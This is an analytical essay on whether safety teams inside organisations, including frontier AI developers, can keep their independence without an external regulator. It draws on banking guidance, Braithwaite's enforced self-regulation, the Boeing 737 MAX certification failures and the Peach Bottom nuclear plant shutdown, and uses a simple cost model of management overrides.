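# Whether internal safety independence can hold without an external regulator

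## What internal safety independence means and what a regulator adds

Internal safety independence is the ability of people inside an organisation to reach a judgement about risk, report it and act on it when the managers they check would prefer otherwise. Nuclear plants, drug companies and banks employ such people, and in those industries a public regulator with legal powers backs them. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have set up safety teams and review boards, mostly without such backing. Whether these teams and boards can stay independent is as much a question about organisations as about AI, and much of the evidence comes from older industries.

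Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, the head of safety tells the chief executive that the release should wait three weeks, because the tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons are half finished and the results so far look bad. The chief executive wants to go ahead to answer a competitor's launch. Both may be sincere, and the head of safety may be wrong. What makes the objection count?

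A company's *internal safety function* is the team, officer or review board that assesses risks and objects to unsafe decisions. Its objections may count simply because the current chief executive listens, in which case the protection lasts only as long as that chief executive stays. More durable protection has to come from how the company has arranged the function's job.

### The five parts of independence

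A safety function needs access to information, a reporting line that bypasses the managers it checks, resources of its own, protection from removal, and authority to stop an activity. A company can grant any of these without the others. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), international guidance on how banks should run themselves, includes all five, mostly in a few paragraphs about the chief risk officer.

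Internal safety independence depends on access to information. The head of safety could object on Friday only because someone had handed over the test results. An officer who sees only the product team's summary slides will object less often, and about the wrong things. Insiders start with an advantage over any outsider, but the company has to choose to use it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, described an Australian drug subsidiary where headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date.

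A safety team's reporting line matters because an objection that has to pass through the executive whose plan it criticises may reach the board softened or not at all. Under the Basel guidance, the risk officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee and meets them without executives in the room. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which a team checks whether the company's risk management works and answers to the board instead of senior management. Few companies have promised such a team. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and seven of them got 0% for internal audit. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The scores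 cover only written policies, so a company whose policy doesn't mention its audit team would also get 0% for internal audit.

Resources include staff, money and, in AI, computing time, which product teams also want. A safety team could have the right to test every model but depend on the head of research to allocate the machines. It might get all the computing time it asks for in a quiet month but only a tenth of that in the month before a big release, and so finish its tests after the launch even though nobody told it to keep quiet.

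Protection from removal covers more than dismissal, since a manager can also withhold a bonus or abolish a post in a reorganisation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions at AI companies, reduces the test to who can fire the checker and who pays the checker's pension. Under the Basel guidance, the board or its risk committee must approve a risk officer's dismissal. The bank should also disclose the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, the official body that oversees the bank.

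Companies are slowest to hand over the authority to stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count the power to warn, audit or recommend as control. They ask who can halt the work, and they want evidence that someone has used or tested that power, because an untried one is "a claim, not a fact". The form of the power also matters. According to a footnote in the Basel guidance, some banks let the risk officer veto a loan but not approve one, since an officer who has approved a loan is badly placed to criticise it later. A head of safety who signs off each model would have the same problem.

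The parts depend on one another, and a function that has only some of them can be nearly useless. For example, a review board that can veto any release has the strongest power on the list, but it will have no occasion to use it if it sees only the documents the product team submits. Similarly, a safety officer may meet the company's board every month and have a large budget, but if the chief executive can end the officer's contract at a week's notice, the officer can probably make only one serious objection before being dismissed.

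Partial independence exists in law too. Under *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must give its data protection officer resources and access to its data operations. It may not instruct the officer in how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. But the article doesn't give the officer the power to halt anything, and the officer reports to "the highest management level", which may well be the people whose plan is in question.

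### Override and erosion

Independence can fail in two ways. An *override* is a management decision to go ahead despite the safety function's objection. It has a date and a responsible person, such as a chief executive who releases the model on Tuesday anyway. An override is not necessarily a mistake, since safety officers can misjudge risks, and a company that never overrode them would have handed them control of the business. It matters more whether the override is recorded and has consequences for the person responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a written record, made before the decision takes effect, that names whoever dismissed the warning.

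*Erosion* is the gradual loss of independence without any single decision to override the safety team. For example, the head of safety leaves and the post stays empty for seven months. The successor reports to the head of product for now. The next year's safety budget stays flat while the number of models doubles, and someone changes the release policy from "must complete testing" to "should consider testing". Each of these steps has an innocent explanation, which in some cases will be true.

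Erosion can also hide overrides, because a safety officer who expects to be overruled stops objecting. The company's records then show no overrides, just as they would if management always listened. The number of stops is similarly ambiguous. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may come from vigilant supervision or from poor control earlier in the process. In the extreme case, which organisation theorists call *decoupling*, a company keeps the formal structure for show while practice goes on unchanged, and the committee still meets but has no effect on decisions.

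### What a regulator can do

An *external regulator* is a public body outside the organisation with legal power to inspect it, license its activity and punish it. All three powers have counterparts in the IAEA's *Regulatory framework*, a summary of what the International Atomic Energy Agency expects of national nuclear regulators. For *inspection*, the agency expects both announced and unannounced visits. *Licensing* is the power to withhold permission. Applicants must demonstrate that an activity is safe and get authorisation before starting it, unless the rules exempt it or require only a notification. *Sanction* is the power to impose a penalty. The agency calls this enforcement, which also includes orders to correct a fault.

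None of these powers belongs to the safety function. They change the position of the people it argues with, and each can support every one of the five parts:

| | Inspection | Licensing | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to information | Inspectors compare what the function saw with what the files contain | The company needs a safety case to apply, so it has reason to give the function the data | Hiding or falsifying results carries a penalty |
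| Reporting line | Inspectors talk to the head of safety with no executive present | A licence condition fixes whom the head of safety reports to | Executives who edit or block a report to the board face a fine |
| Resources | Inspectors count empty posts and unfinished tests | A licence condition sets minimum staffing | Fines make a thin safety budget more expensive |
| Protection from removal | Management has to explain a dismissal to inspectors | The regulator can insist on approving the successor | Retaliation carries a penalty |
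| Authority to stop | Inspectors read the record of overrides | An unresolved objection can hold up permission | Going ahead against a sound objection exposes executives personally |

A regulator could do all of these things, and existing regulators do some of them, unevenly. Licensing probably makes the largest difference to authority to stop, because the Tuesday release doesn't happen until the regulator agrees, whereas without a licence requirement it happens unless somebody prevents it. The head of safety's unfinished tests also become a gap in the licence application. Inspection seems better suited to dealing with erosion, if inspectors come often enough to notice the empty post.

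Braithwaite designed a scheme around this relationship. Each company would write its own safety rules for a government agency to approve, and would run its own inspection group to enforce them. The compliance director would have to tell the agency every time management overruled the group, and failing to do so would be a crime. Government inspectors would spend most of their effort protecting the group's independence and auditing how tough it was. The scheme was a proposal, but Braithwaite found parts of it already in use in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. Under it, the chief executive in the Friday meeting could still say no to the head of safety, but couldn't keep the refusal from the agency.

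### Self-regulation, hired auditors and advisory panels

Three other arrangements are often called independent oversight. The first, *self-regulation*, means rules that a company or an industry sets and polices for itself. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, explains that lawyers usually use the word only for rules set collectively and treat a firm's private standards separately. In either sense, self-regulation concerns where the rules come from, while internal independence concerns whether anyone inside the firm can hold managers to them. A firm's safety officers could be unable to enforce strict rules whether the industry or the state wrote them.

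An external auditor is an outsider, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has four separate layers, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It has no regulator, which would be a fifth layer. The accord is a *voluntary commitment*, which a company can change or drop without breaking any law. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms in nearly the same words. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire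 the auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Outside evaluators can come quite close to being an internal function. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving them continuing access to a company's internal systems, agreeing terms on independence and legal protection in advance, and escalating serious concerns to the board or another oversight body. This would give evaluators information and a reporting line. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still not consider it supervision, because an evaluator can't stop anything and, if paid by the company, may lose the work by disagreeing.

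An advisory panel has even less independence. The company picks its members, decides what to show them and can ignore their advice. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, an article on the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives three conditions for turning such a group into real oversight. The company must not be able to take back the group's funding, the group must control its own membership, and the company must not be able to change the group's standards for convenience.

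### Necessary or sufficient

Whether a regulator is necessary for internal independence to last is a separate question from whether inspection, licensing and sanction are sufficient to produce it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and had voiced concerns for years before the bank collapsed in 2023. The case counts against the idea that legal powers are enough, but it doesn't show whether internal independence could last at banks without a regulator.

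The *dependence thesis* is the claim that internal independence lasts only where an external regulator backs it. A 2026 commentary in Just Security comes close to this, arguing that internal accountability at AI companies often falls short and that effective external accountability is essential. Under the thesis, a regulator is necessary but may not be sufficient, so a regulated company whose safety function collapsed would not refute it. A regulated company with a strong safety function is only weak evidence for it, because a bad accident can lead both the company to strengthen its safety staff and a legislature to create a regulator. The most informative cases are organisations with no regulator, followed for long enough to include a change of leadership and at least one objection that was expensive to accept. If even one of them kept all five parts of internal independence, the thesis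 as worded is false. A weaker version, that such organisations are rare, could still be true and would matter a good deal to anyone deciding how far to rely on a company's safety team.

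## The argument that internal independence needs an outside enforcer

The dependence thesis rests on five premises:

1. Independence matters only when the safety function opposes something management wants.
2. Whatever management grants the safety function, management can take back.
3. So something outside management's control has to make taking it back expensive.
4. Only a regulator that can inspect, license and punish does this reliably.
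5. Frontier AI developers mostly have no such regulator.

The argument's parts come from economic history, organisation theory and research on corporate crime, and it has no single author. Some of the same sources contain good objections to it.

### Disagreement as the test

Braithwaite argued that a company left to police itself will stop violations that cost it money or do not affect profit, and a few profitable ones to maintain staff discipline. To show employees that specifications mattered, one drug company rejected a batch that was slightly too strong, although the government would probably never have noticed. Managers commonly ignore more expensive recommendations. If this is right, years of good relations between a safety team and its managers are weak evidence of independence, because the team may never have asked for anything expensive.

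But independence is useful even when top management would agree with the safety team, since bad news often doesn't reach the top. When Allied Chemical polluted the James River with Kepone, a pesticide, its chief executive didn't know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A safety officer who could bypass the plant managers might have helped a chief executive who wanted to obey the law. So it is too strong to say that independence matters only when it goes against management's interests. The rest of the argument needs only the milder claim that independence is hardest to keep in those cases.

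### Promises that can be taken back

A chief executive can sincerely adopt a safety charter and still amend it two years later. Economists call this a problem of *credible commitment*, because others can rely on a promise only if breaking it would be hard or unprofitable for the person who made it. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied this problem in the English monarchy. They point out that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. The Stuart kings extracted loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. Of the £111,891 the Crown borrowed in 1604–5, nominally for one year, £20,363 was still unpaid in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and within nine years government borrowing had grown more than tenfold.

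A ruler can also earn trust by behaving well for a long time. North and Weingast think this has seldom worked, mainly because rulers ran into financial trouble, above all in wartime. A king whose survival was in doubt cared less about whether anyone would lend to him in ten years, so defaulting looked more attractive and his reputation protected lenders least when they most needed it. An AI company that believes a rival is about to overtake it may be in a position similar to the king's, with its safety team in the position of the lenders.

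The comparison may exaggerate how much power a chief executive has. Braithwaite thought it a mistake to assume that the people at the top control everything in a company. Chief executives can't keep antagonising groups whose help they will need later, and a safety department headed by a senior vice-president is one of those groups. Braithwaite had seen many drug companies where tough compliance staff frequently won arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first. In some of them, the quality control director signed a written decision on every batch, and only the company president could overrule it, also in writing. Few presidents would take personal responsibility for a dubious batch when a single batch mattered so little to them.

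This is evidence that management can't always take back what it has granted, but it is weaker evidence about AI companies. The drug companies already had a regulator, so their compliance staff may have drawn their power from it. A frontier model also matters much more to a chief executive than one batch of tablets. Braithwaite also admitted that complete protection was impossible. Managers who can't control the compliance group through reporting lines can use its budget. If the company prevents that too, they can still refuse travel requests, assign bad offices and reshuffle the staff.

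### Outside pressure and structures for show

Someone beyond management's control may therefore have to penalise backsliding, but they could be inside the organisation. Parliament was part of the English state, yet it could restrain the Crown because the Crown needed its consent and because it represented people with wealth to lose. A company's equivalent might be a board or a shareholder with a veto that management couldn't remove.

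Outside pressure can also produce a safety team that the company ignores. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Organisations can keep that legitimacy without disrupting their work by decoupling the structures from what they do day to day. A company puts up no-smoking signs partly to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them, and a safety department can serve the same purpose. A company may therefore face severe consequences from outsiders for abolishing its safety team but none for ignoring it. To prevent this, outsiders need to see how the company treats the team's advice.

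Close outside inspection can make internal reports less candid. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules that required every drug-testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that reported to management, so that managers couldn't plead ignorance. Drug companies objected that if FDA inspectors could read the reports, the units would write them for the inspectors and stop being frank. The FDA accepted the argument and decided that inspectors wouldn't routinely ask for the findings. Braithwaite's scheme, which he called *enforced self-regulation*, was a compromise in which the compliance group's reports would stay private as long as management followed its advice.

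### A model of an override

A small model makes it easier to see what each of a regulator's powers does. All its numbers are invented. Suppose management gains B by overriding a safety objection. The override costs c inside the company, in resignations and bad feeling. There is a chance q that the override comes to light, and a loss L if it does. Management overrides when

B > c + qL

Let B be $200 million and c be $10 million.

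| Situation | q | L | c + qL | Does management override? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulator | 0.1 | $500m | $60m | Yes |
| Larger penalty only | 0.1 | $1bn | $110m | Yes |
| Inspection only | 0.6 | $500m | $310m | No |
| Inspection and a larger penalty | 0.6 | $1bn | $610m | No |

Inspection raises q, the chance that an override is discovered, and sanctions raise L, the loss if it is. Because the two multiply, a large fine does little to deter an override that will probably stay secret. If q is 0.1, the loss must exceed $1.9 billion to deter management, whereas a loss of $500 million is enough if q is above 0.38.

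Under licensing, a company needs permission before it acts, so overruling the safety team is no longer enough to collect the $200 million. A public launch is also much harder to hide than an internal objection, so the chance of getting caught launching without a licence is close to 1. Even with L at $500 million, going ahead then costs about $510 million. Licensing works less well if the company only wants to use the model internally, where outsiders might not notice. It also fails if the company gets its licence by leaving the objection out of the application.

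Kepone earned Allied about $600,000 a year, but the pollution cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary restitution, or fifty years of profit. Even if a full year's profit had depended on polluting, and leaving out c, polluting would have been worth the risk only if the chance of exposure that year was below 2%. Braithwaite had little doubt that Allied would have fixed the problem if an internal group had found it and threatened to tell the environmental regulator. That may be right, but top management learned of the violations too late to weigh the profit against the risk beforehand.

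The model leaves out several other factors, not all of which favour the dependence thesis. The largest is probably the company's own loss from an accident. If going ahead carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $4 billion, the expected cost of an override rises by $200 million. In the "no regulator" row, that raises the cost from $60 million to $260 million, which is enough to make management back down. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else unless somebody makes the company pay for it.

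Managers also have convictions. Some would refuse to release a product they thought dangerous, whatever the gain. Others are so sure that the product is safe, or that a less careful competitor will release something worse, that they would go ahead even at a cost of $610 million. And a manager whose company is fighting for survival may give little weight to future losses, as North and Weingast's kings did in wartime. If that manager counts a future loss at a quarter of its value, the billion-dollar loss in the last row shrinks to $250 million, the cost of the override falls to $160 million, and the override goes ahead despite the inspectors.

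### Why a regulator and not someone else

The model doesn't specify who exposes the override or who imposes the loss. Journalists, courts, insurers and the company's own engineers can each do some of this, and part of Allied's costs came from settlements. The claim that only a regulator does both reliably is the hardest of the five to defend.

One advantage of a regulator is that it can hold all three powers together and recruit people inside the company. Under enforced self-regulation, the compliance director would have a legal duty to report overrulings. This would push q towards 1 without the government hiring many more inspectors, since the director would already know about the override. Braithwaite expected most managers to give in rather than face an investigation, and worried that they might give in too often. Government backing can also help managers. Braithwaite cites the economist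 Thomas Schelling's observation that bosses have trouble getting workers to wear safety helmets until they can say the government insists.

A regulator can also vary L. Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which is cheap and which it uses most. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and fines, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite writes that companies cooperate at the base because they know the regulator can climb. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company will hardly ever use it. Braithwaite made a similar point in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, where he argued that regulators can be gentler when they have severe penalties available, provided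 they also have milder ones.

The best alternative to a regulator as an outside enforcer is a company's competitors. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova, 2011) describes industries whose members come to believe that one company's failure could ruin them all. Nine months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets safety standards for their plants and inspects them. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed up to 4,000 people in 1984, chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care, which had spread to 53 countries by 2010. In such industries, competitors have a selfish reason to watch one another, and they understand the technology better than most government inspectors do.

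Omarova wanted banks to do the same, but not in place of the state. She argues that self-regulation needs a formal framework of government regulation and enforcement around it, and reports a broad consensus among scholars on this. The nuclear operators, for instance, already had a strong federal regulator and feared that new laws might close their plants. Her examples therefore suggest that a regulator need not do the work itself, but they don't show an industry managing without one. Frontier AI developers might form a community of fate more easily than banks, since there are few of them and one disaster could lead to legislation against them all. But they are also racing each other, and Omarova's theory gives no reason to expect a community of fate before such a disaster.

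Zaring, in *Fateful Bankers*, a reply to Omarova, found the proposal plausible but doubted that banks would fear the threat behind it. Financial regulators had the power to destroy a badly run bank, their "shotgun behind the door", but had often been unwilling to use it. Omarova herself described regulators who did the industry's bidding, and banks would have little reason to police themselves out of fear of such regulators. Still, Zaring didn't think the threat was empty. In 2008 the US Treasury forced the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns at $2 a share and let another, Lehman Brothers, fail.

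This is also the main problem with the claim that a regulator is reliable. Suppose the regulator in the last row of the table discovers the override but has only a one-in-ten chance of imposing the penalty. The expected cost drops from $610 million to $70 million, and management goes ahead with the override. In a later summary, Braithwaite warned that business will capture a regulator, bending it to serve the industry, unless third parties are also involved. A regulator can even weaken a company's sense of responsibility. One drug executive told Braithwaite that if the company fudged its research results, it was the health department's job to find out.

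*Self-Regulation in the Regulatory Void* (Short, 2013) examines self-regulation where government regulation is missing or deficient. According to Silbey's summary in *Organizational Challenges to Regulatory Enforcement and Compliance*, self-regulation can achieve public goals when a robust but judicious government regime surrounds it. Companies seldom adopt it under those conditions and more often do so to fill a regulatory gap. Short considers its prospects especially bleak where the industry's own political opposition created the gap. An industry strong enough to keep regulators out can presumably ignore its own rules too. But Short doesn't treat the state as a dependable remedy either, and notes that failures of government regulation have rivalled those of self-regulation.

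Omarova and Short support the claim that other enforcers do better with a competent regulator behind them, but none of this establishes that only a regulator can impose serious consequences for an override. They argue mostly from cases, and statistical tests of self-regulation are a separate body of evidence.

The last premise, that frontier AI developers mostly lack a regulator, is the only one that a legislature could make false next year. There are already substantial exceptions. The European Union can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them, and China makes companies register public chatbots before launch. If those powers grow, or turn out to be stronger than they look, the conclusion about AI companies would fail even if the other four premises were true.

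### Boeing's delegated certification

If governments gave AI companies a regulator with all three powers, would that be enough? Boeing has had such a regulator for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can inspect Boeing's work, refuse to certify an aircraft and fine the company. But the FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything, so it authorises Boeing employees, who are still paid by Boeing, to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

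Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The final report of the US House transportation committee (September 2020) cited a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who were authorized to act on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found several cases in which these employees failed to pass important information to the FAA. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing but took them no further when the company didn't make adequate changes. FAA officials also told the committee that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request.

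In terms of the model, L was potentially enormous and the FAA could refuse permission, but q was low because the people meant to inform the regulator had reasons to keep quiet. Delegation made this worse than an ordinary failure of internal independence, because the FAA relied for information on the same employees who served as Boeing's internal check. Pressure on them therefore weakened both the internal check and the FAA's oversight. The FAA did not use its strongest power, grounding the aircraft, until after the second crash.

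Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA approval over who does this work at Boeing and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them. Braithwaite had this kind of protection in mind, and it seems to have helped somewhat. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that left fewer opportunities for interference. Managers could still retaliate, though, through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

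The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation in May 2025 for three years. That September it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The FAA found out about this, unlike in 2016. But the proposed fines were small compared with the price of a single 737 MAX, which sells for tens of millions of dollars. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the agency's own inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks.

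## Nuclear safety review boards and the power to shut a plant

Like Boeing, American nuclear operators do most of their own safety checking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects their plants, also sets rules about who does the checking and whom they report to. The industry also runs its own inspectorate, which has no legal powers. In the mid-1980s all three kinds of checker were watching the same badly run plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, so their results can be compared.

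### Review boards, quality staff and whistleblowers

A nuclear review board is a group of experienced people who examine a plant's safety but have no part in running it. Such boards typically review proposed changes to the plant or its licence, rule violations and serious operating problems. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes the nine-member board at Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant. Six members were company employees and three were outside consultants the company had recently added. Each member needed a degree in science or engineering and at least five years of technical experience.

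The board reported to the executive vice president for nuclear power and sent copies of its reports to the chief executive. Its chairman also met the head of a committee of outside directors. So a complaint about the vice president's own plans went first to the vice president, but other people would see it.

Quality assurance staff carry out routine audits and inspections. Under Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, they must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions work. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". This wording was current as of August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

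Another rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars plant owners from punishing employees for, among other things, telling the NRC about a possible violation, as the NRC reminded the industry in *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984). The penalties in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) include fines and the loss of the plant's licence. An employee who has raised a concern can still be dismissed for a legitimate unrelated reason, so motives can be disputed. But the NRC does pursue such cases, and individuals can also be liable. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's bulletin, describes a case at the St. Lucie plant in Florida in which a vice president cancelled a contract worker's assignment partly because the worker had logged a concern. The NRC fined the company and cited the vice president personally for deliberate misconduct.

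In Britain, condition 13 of the nuclear site licence requires an operator to refer certain safety matters to a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of its operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation approves the committee's terms of reference. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and give reasons. Braithwaite proposed a similar duty for compliance directors, who would have to report being overruled. Condition 36 addresses erosion by requiring operators to control any change in organisation or resources that might affect safety. Operators such as EDF also employ an internal regulator, whose inspectors work at the power stations but report outside the stations' management.

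In the American system, licensing does the most to protect the quality staff's reporting line. Philadelphia Electric's management structure was part of the technical specifications, the operating conditions attached to its licence. When the company wanted to rearrange its nuclear managers in November 1987, it had to apply to the NRC, which approved the change seven months later. A company with such a licence can't quietly move its quality staff under the plant manager. Sanctions under section 50.7 protect people from removal. Inspection supports access to information, because managers who hide a problem from the quality staff must also hide it from the NRC's inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time. Resources are less protected, because neither Appendix B nor section 50.7 sets a budget. Neither rule gives the quality staff power to shut a reactor, so they depend on the plant's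 managers or the NRC to do it.

### The industry's own inspectorate

Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island, in response to a presidential commission that had told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the change, officials say that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. According to Wallace (2011), some members resisted INPO for its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

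*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, though none of those on loan could come from the company being inspected. The team spent two weeks on site, and INPO graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president read out the grades at a closed meeting of the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. The grades also affected insurance premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show its insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

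INPO has no legal authority over utilities and works through peer pressure and shared experience, as GAO, Congress's auditor, explained in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Its reports are confidential. INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid, an argument similar to the one drug companies had made against showing quality assurance reports to the FDA. NRC inspectors therefore had to read INPO's reports at the plant, and could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

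The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. Nine years earlier, though, the NRC had cut back its team inspections of plant management because INPO was doing something similar. The number of these inspections rose from three in 1979 to ten in 1981, then fell to between three and six a year as self-regulation partly replaced inspection by the regulator. *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported a later comparison by a group founded by Ralph Nader, which found that the NRC's public reports covered fewer than half the shortcomings that INPO had identified. An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's inspections went beyond the NRC's.

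### Peach Bottom before and after the order

Much of what is known about Peach Bottom comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. Together with the NRC's own records, it gives this chronology:

| Date | Pressure from outside | What the company did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
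| December 1984 | INPO finds performance declining and tells the two top executives | Starts an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 | Responds defensively and keeps the plant open |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company and criticises its management | Starts a second programme and puts the manager of its better plant in charge of both |
| October 1986 | INPO raises the grade to 4 | Reorganises its nuclear managers |
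| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant shut | Submits a recovery plan that the NRC does not accept |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again | Reorganises again |
| January 1988 | INPO writes to the directors | Replaces its two top executives in March |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows a restart | Prepares to bring the plant back to full power |

Before the order, more than two years of warnings from INPO produced programmes, reorganisations and an improvement of one grade. Part of the reason, which INPO had identified as early as January 1985, was that plant managers believed somebody higher up might overturn their decisions if they enforced high standards.

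The company's internal checks did no better. By the spring of 1987, an internal investigation had collected allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive on duty in the preceding months. Some played video games. On one occasion, according to an interview in the company's files, everyone in the control room was asleep. Operators threw out a quality assurance inspector who had come to watch a shift change, and laughed about it afterwards, even though Appendix B guaranteed the inspector organisational freedom. The NRC cited the quality assurance programme's failure to identify the problem as one of the issues behind the shutdown.

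Six engineers from General Electric were the ones who got something done. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, without success, and then told the NRC. The agency's regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, and the NRC ordered the plant shut on 31 March. This is probably the clearest evidence from Peach Bottom for the dependence thesis, because the same people gave much the same information to the company and the NRC, and only the NRC, which had legal powers, acted on it. The engineers also had some protection because, although Philadelphia Electric could send them away, General Electric employed them.

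*Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more credit, reporting that its concerns prompted the shutdown order. The official records don't support this. Stello's 1988 NRC staff paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, traces the order to information that operators were asleep or had left the control room unattended. On the day of the order, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* that the NRC had acted on a tip. Pate's own chronology also attributes the order to reports of sleeping operators, and doesn't mention sleeping before that point.

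The NRC had also been slow to act. In June 1985, one of its inspectors saw an operator who appeared to be asleep, and the agency held a meeting about it. A year later it imposed a $200,000 fine for a series of operator errors, its fourth at the plant for violations involving such errors. The agency could have closed Peach Bottom at any time during those 21 months.

The order mainly raised the cost of resisting. Philadelphia Electric reported shutdown costs of $58 million for 1987, 290 times the fine of June 1986. In the model of an override, this is a much larger L, and it came from the licence rather than a penalty. Even the $1.25 million fine that the NRC proposed in August 1988 was small by comparison.

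The company still held out for most of a year. Its August 1987 recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant's staff. When INPO's inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the files of its internal investigation, although the NRC had received the investigation in August. It agreed only after Pate insisted.

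INPO's achievement after the order is harder to dismiss. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of directors that the NRC might well approve the recovery plan, but any improvements were unlikely to last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. He was asking for more than he expected the regulator to require. In January he wrote to the directors again and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. The chairman and Austin retired two months later. The NRC recorded that the next version of the restart plan responded to both the new management and INPO's recommendations.

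INPO probably helped to bring about the change at the top, but a regulator had already closed the company's plant by then. There is no way to tell what the same letter would have done in January 1986, when the reactors were still earning money. Pate did send the chief executive a letter that month calling the plant's standards "unacceptably low", and its main result was a defensive meeting.

Pate also disagreed with the NRC about the remedy. The agency wanted more independent assessment, and the company had responded with new review groups, more quality staff and further groups to oversee those. Pate thought some of these additions were necessary but that together they were excessive, because the managers who ran the plant would feel less responsible for its safety. This is a serious objection to the idea that more internal independence is always better. The company eventually expanded its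 quality organisation and moved it up to report directly to the new executive vice president, but dropped its plan to have quality inspectors continuously watch every shift.

The NRC voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. Its chairman told the company, "We will be watching you very closely," the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

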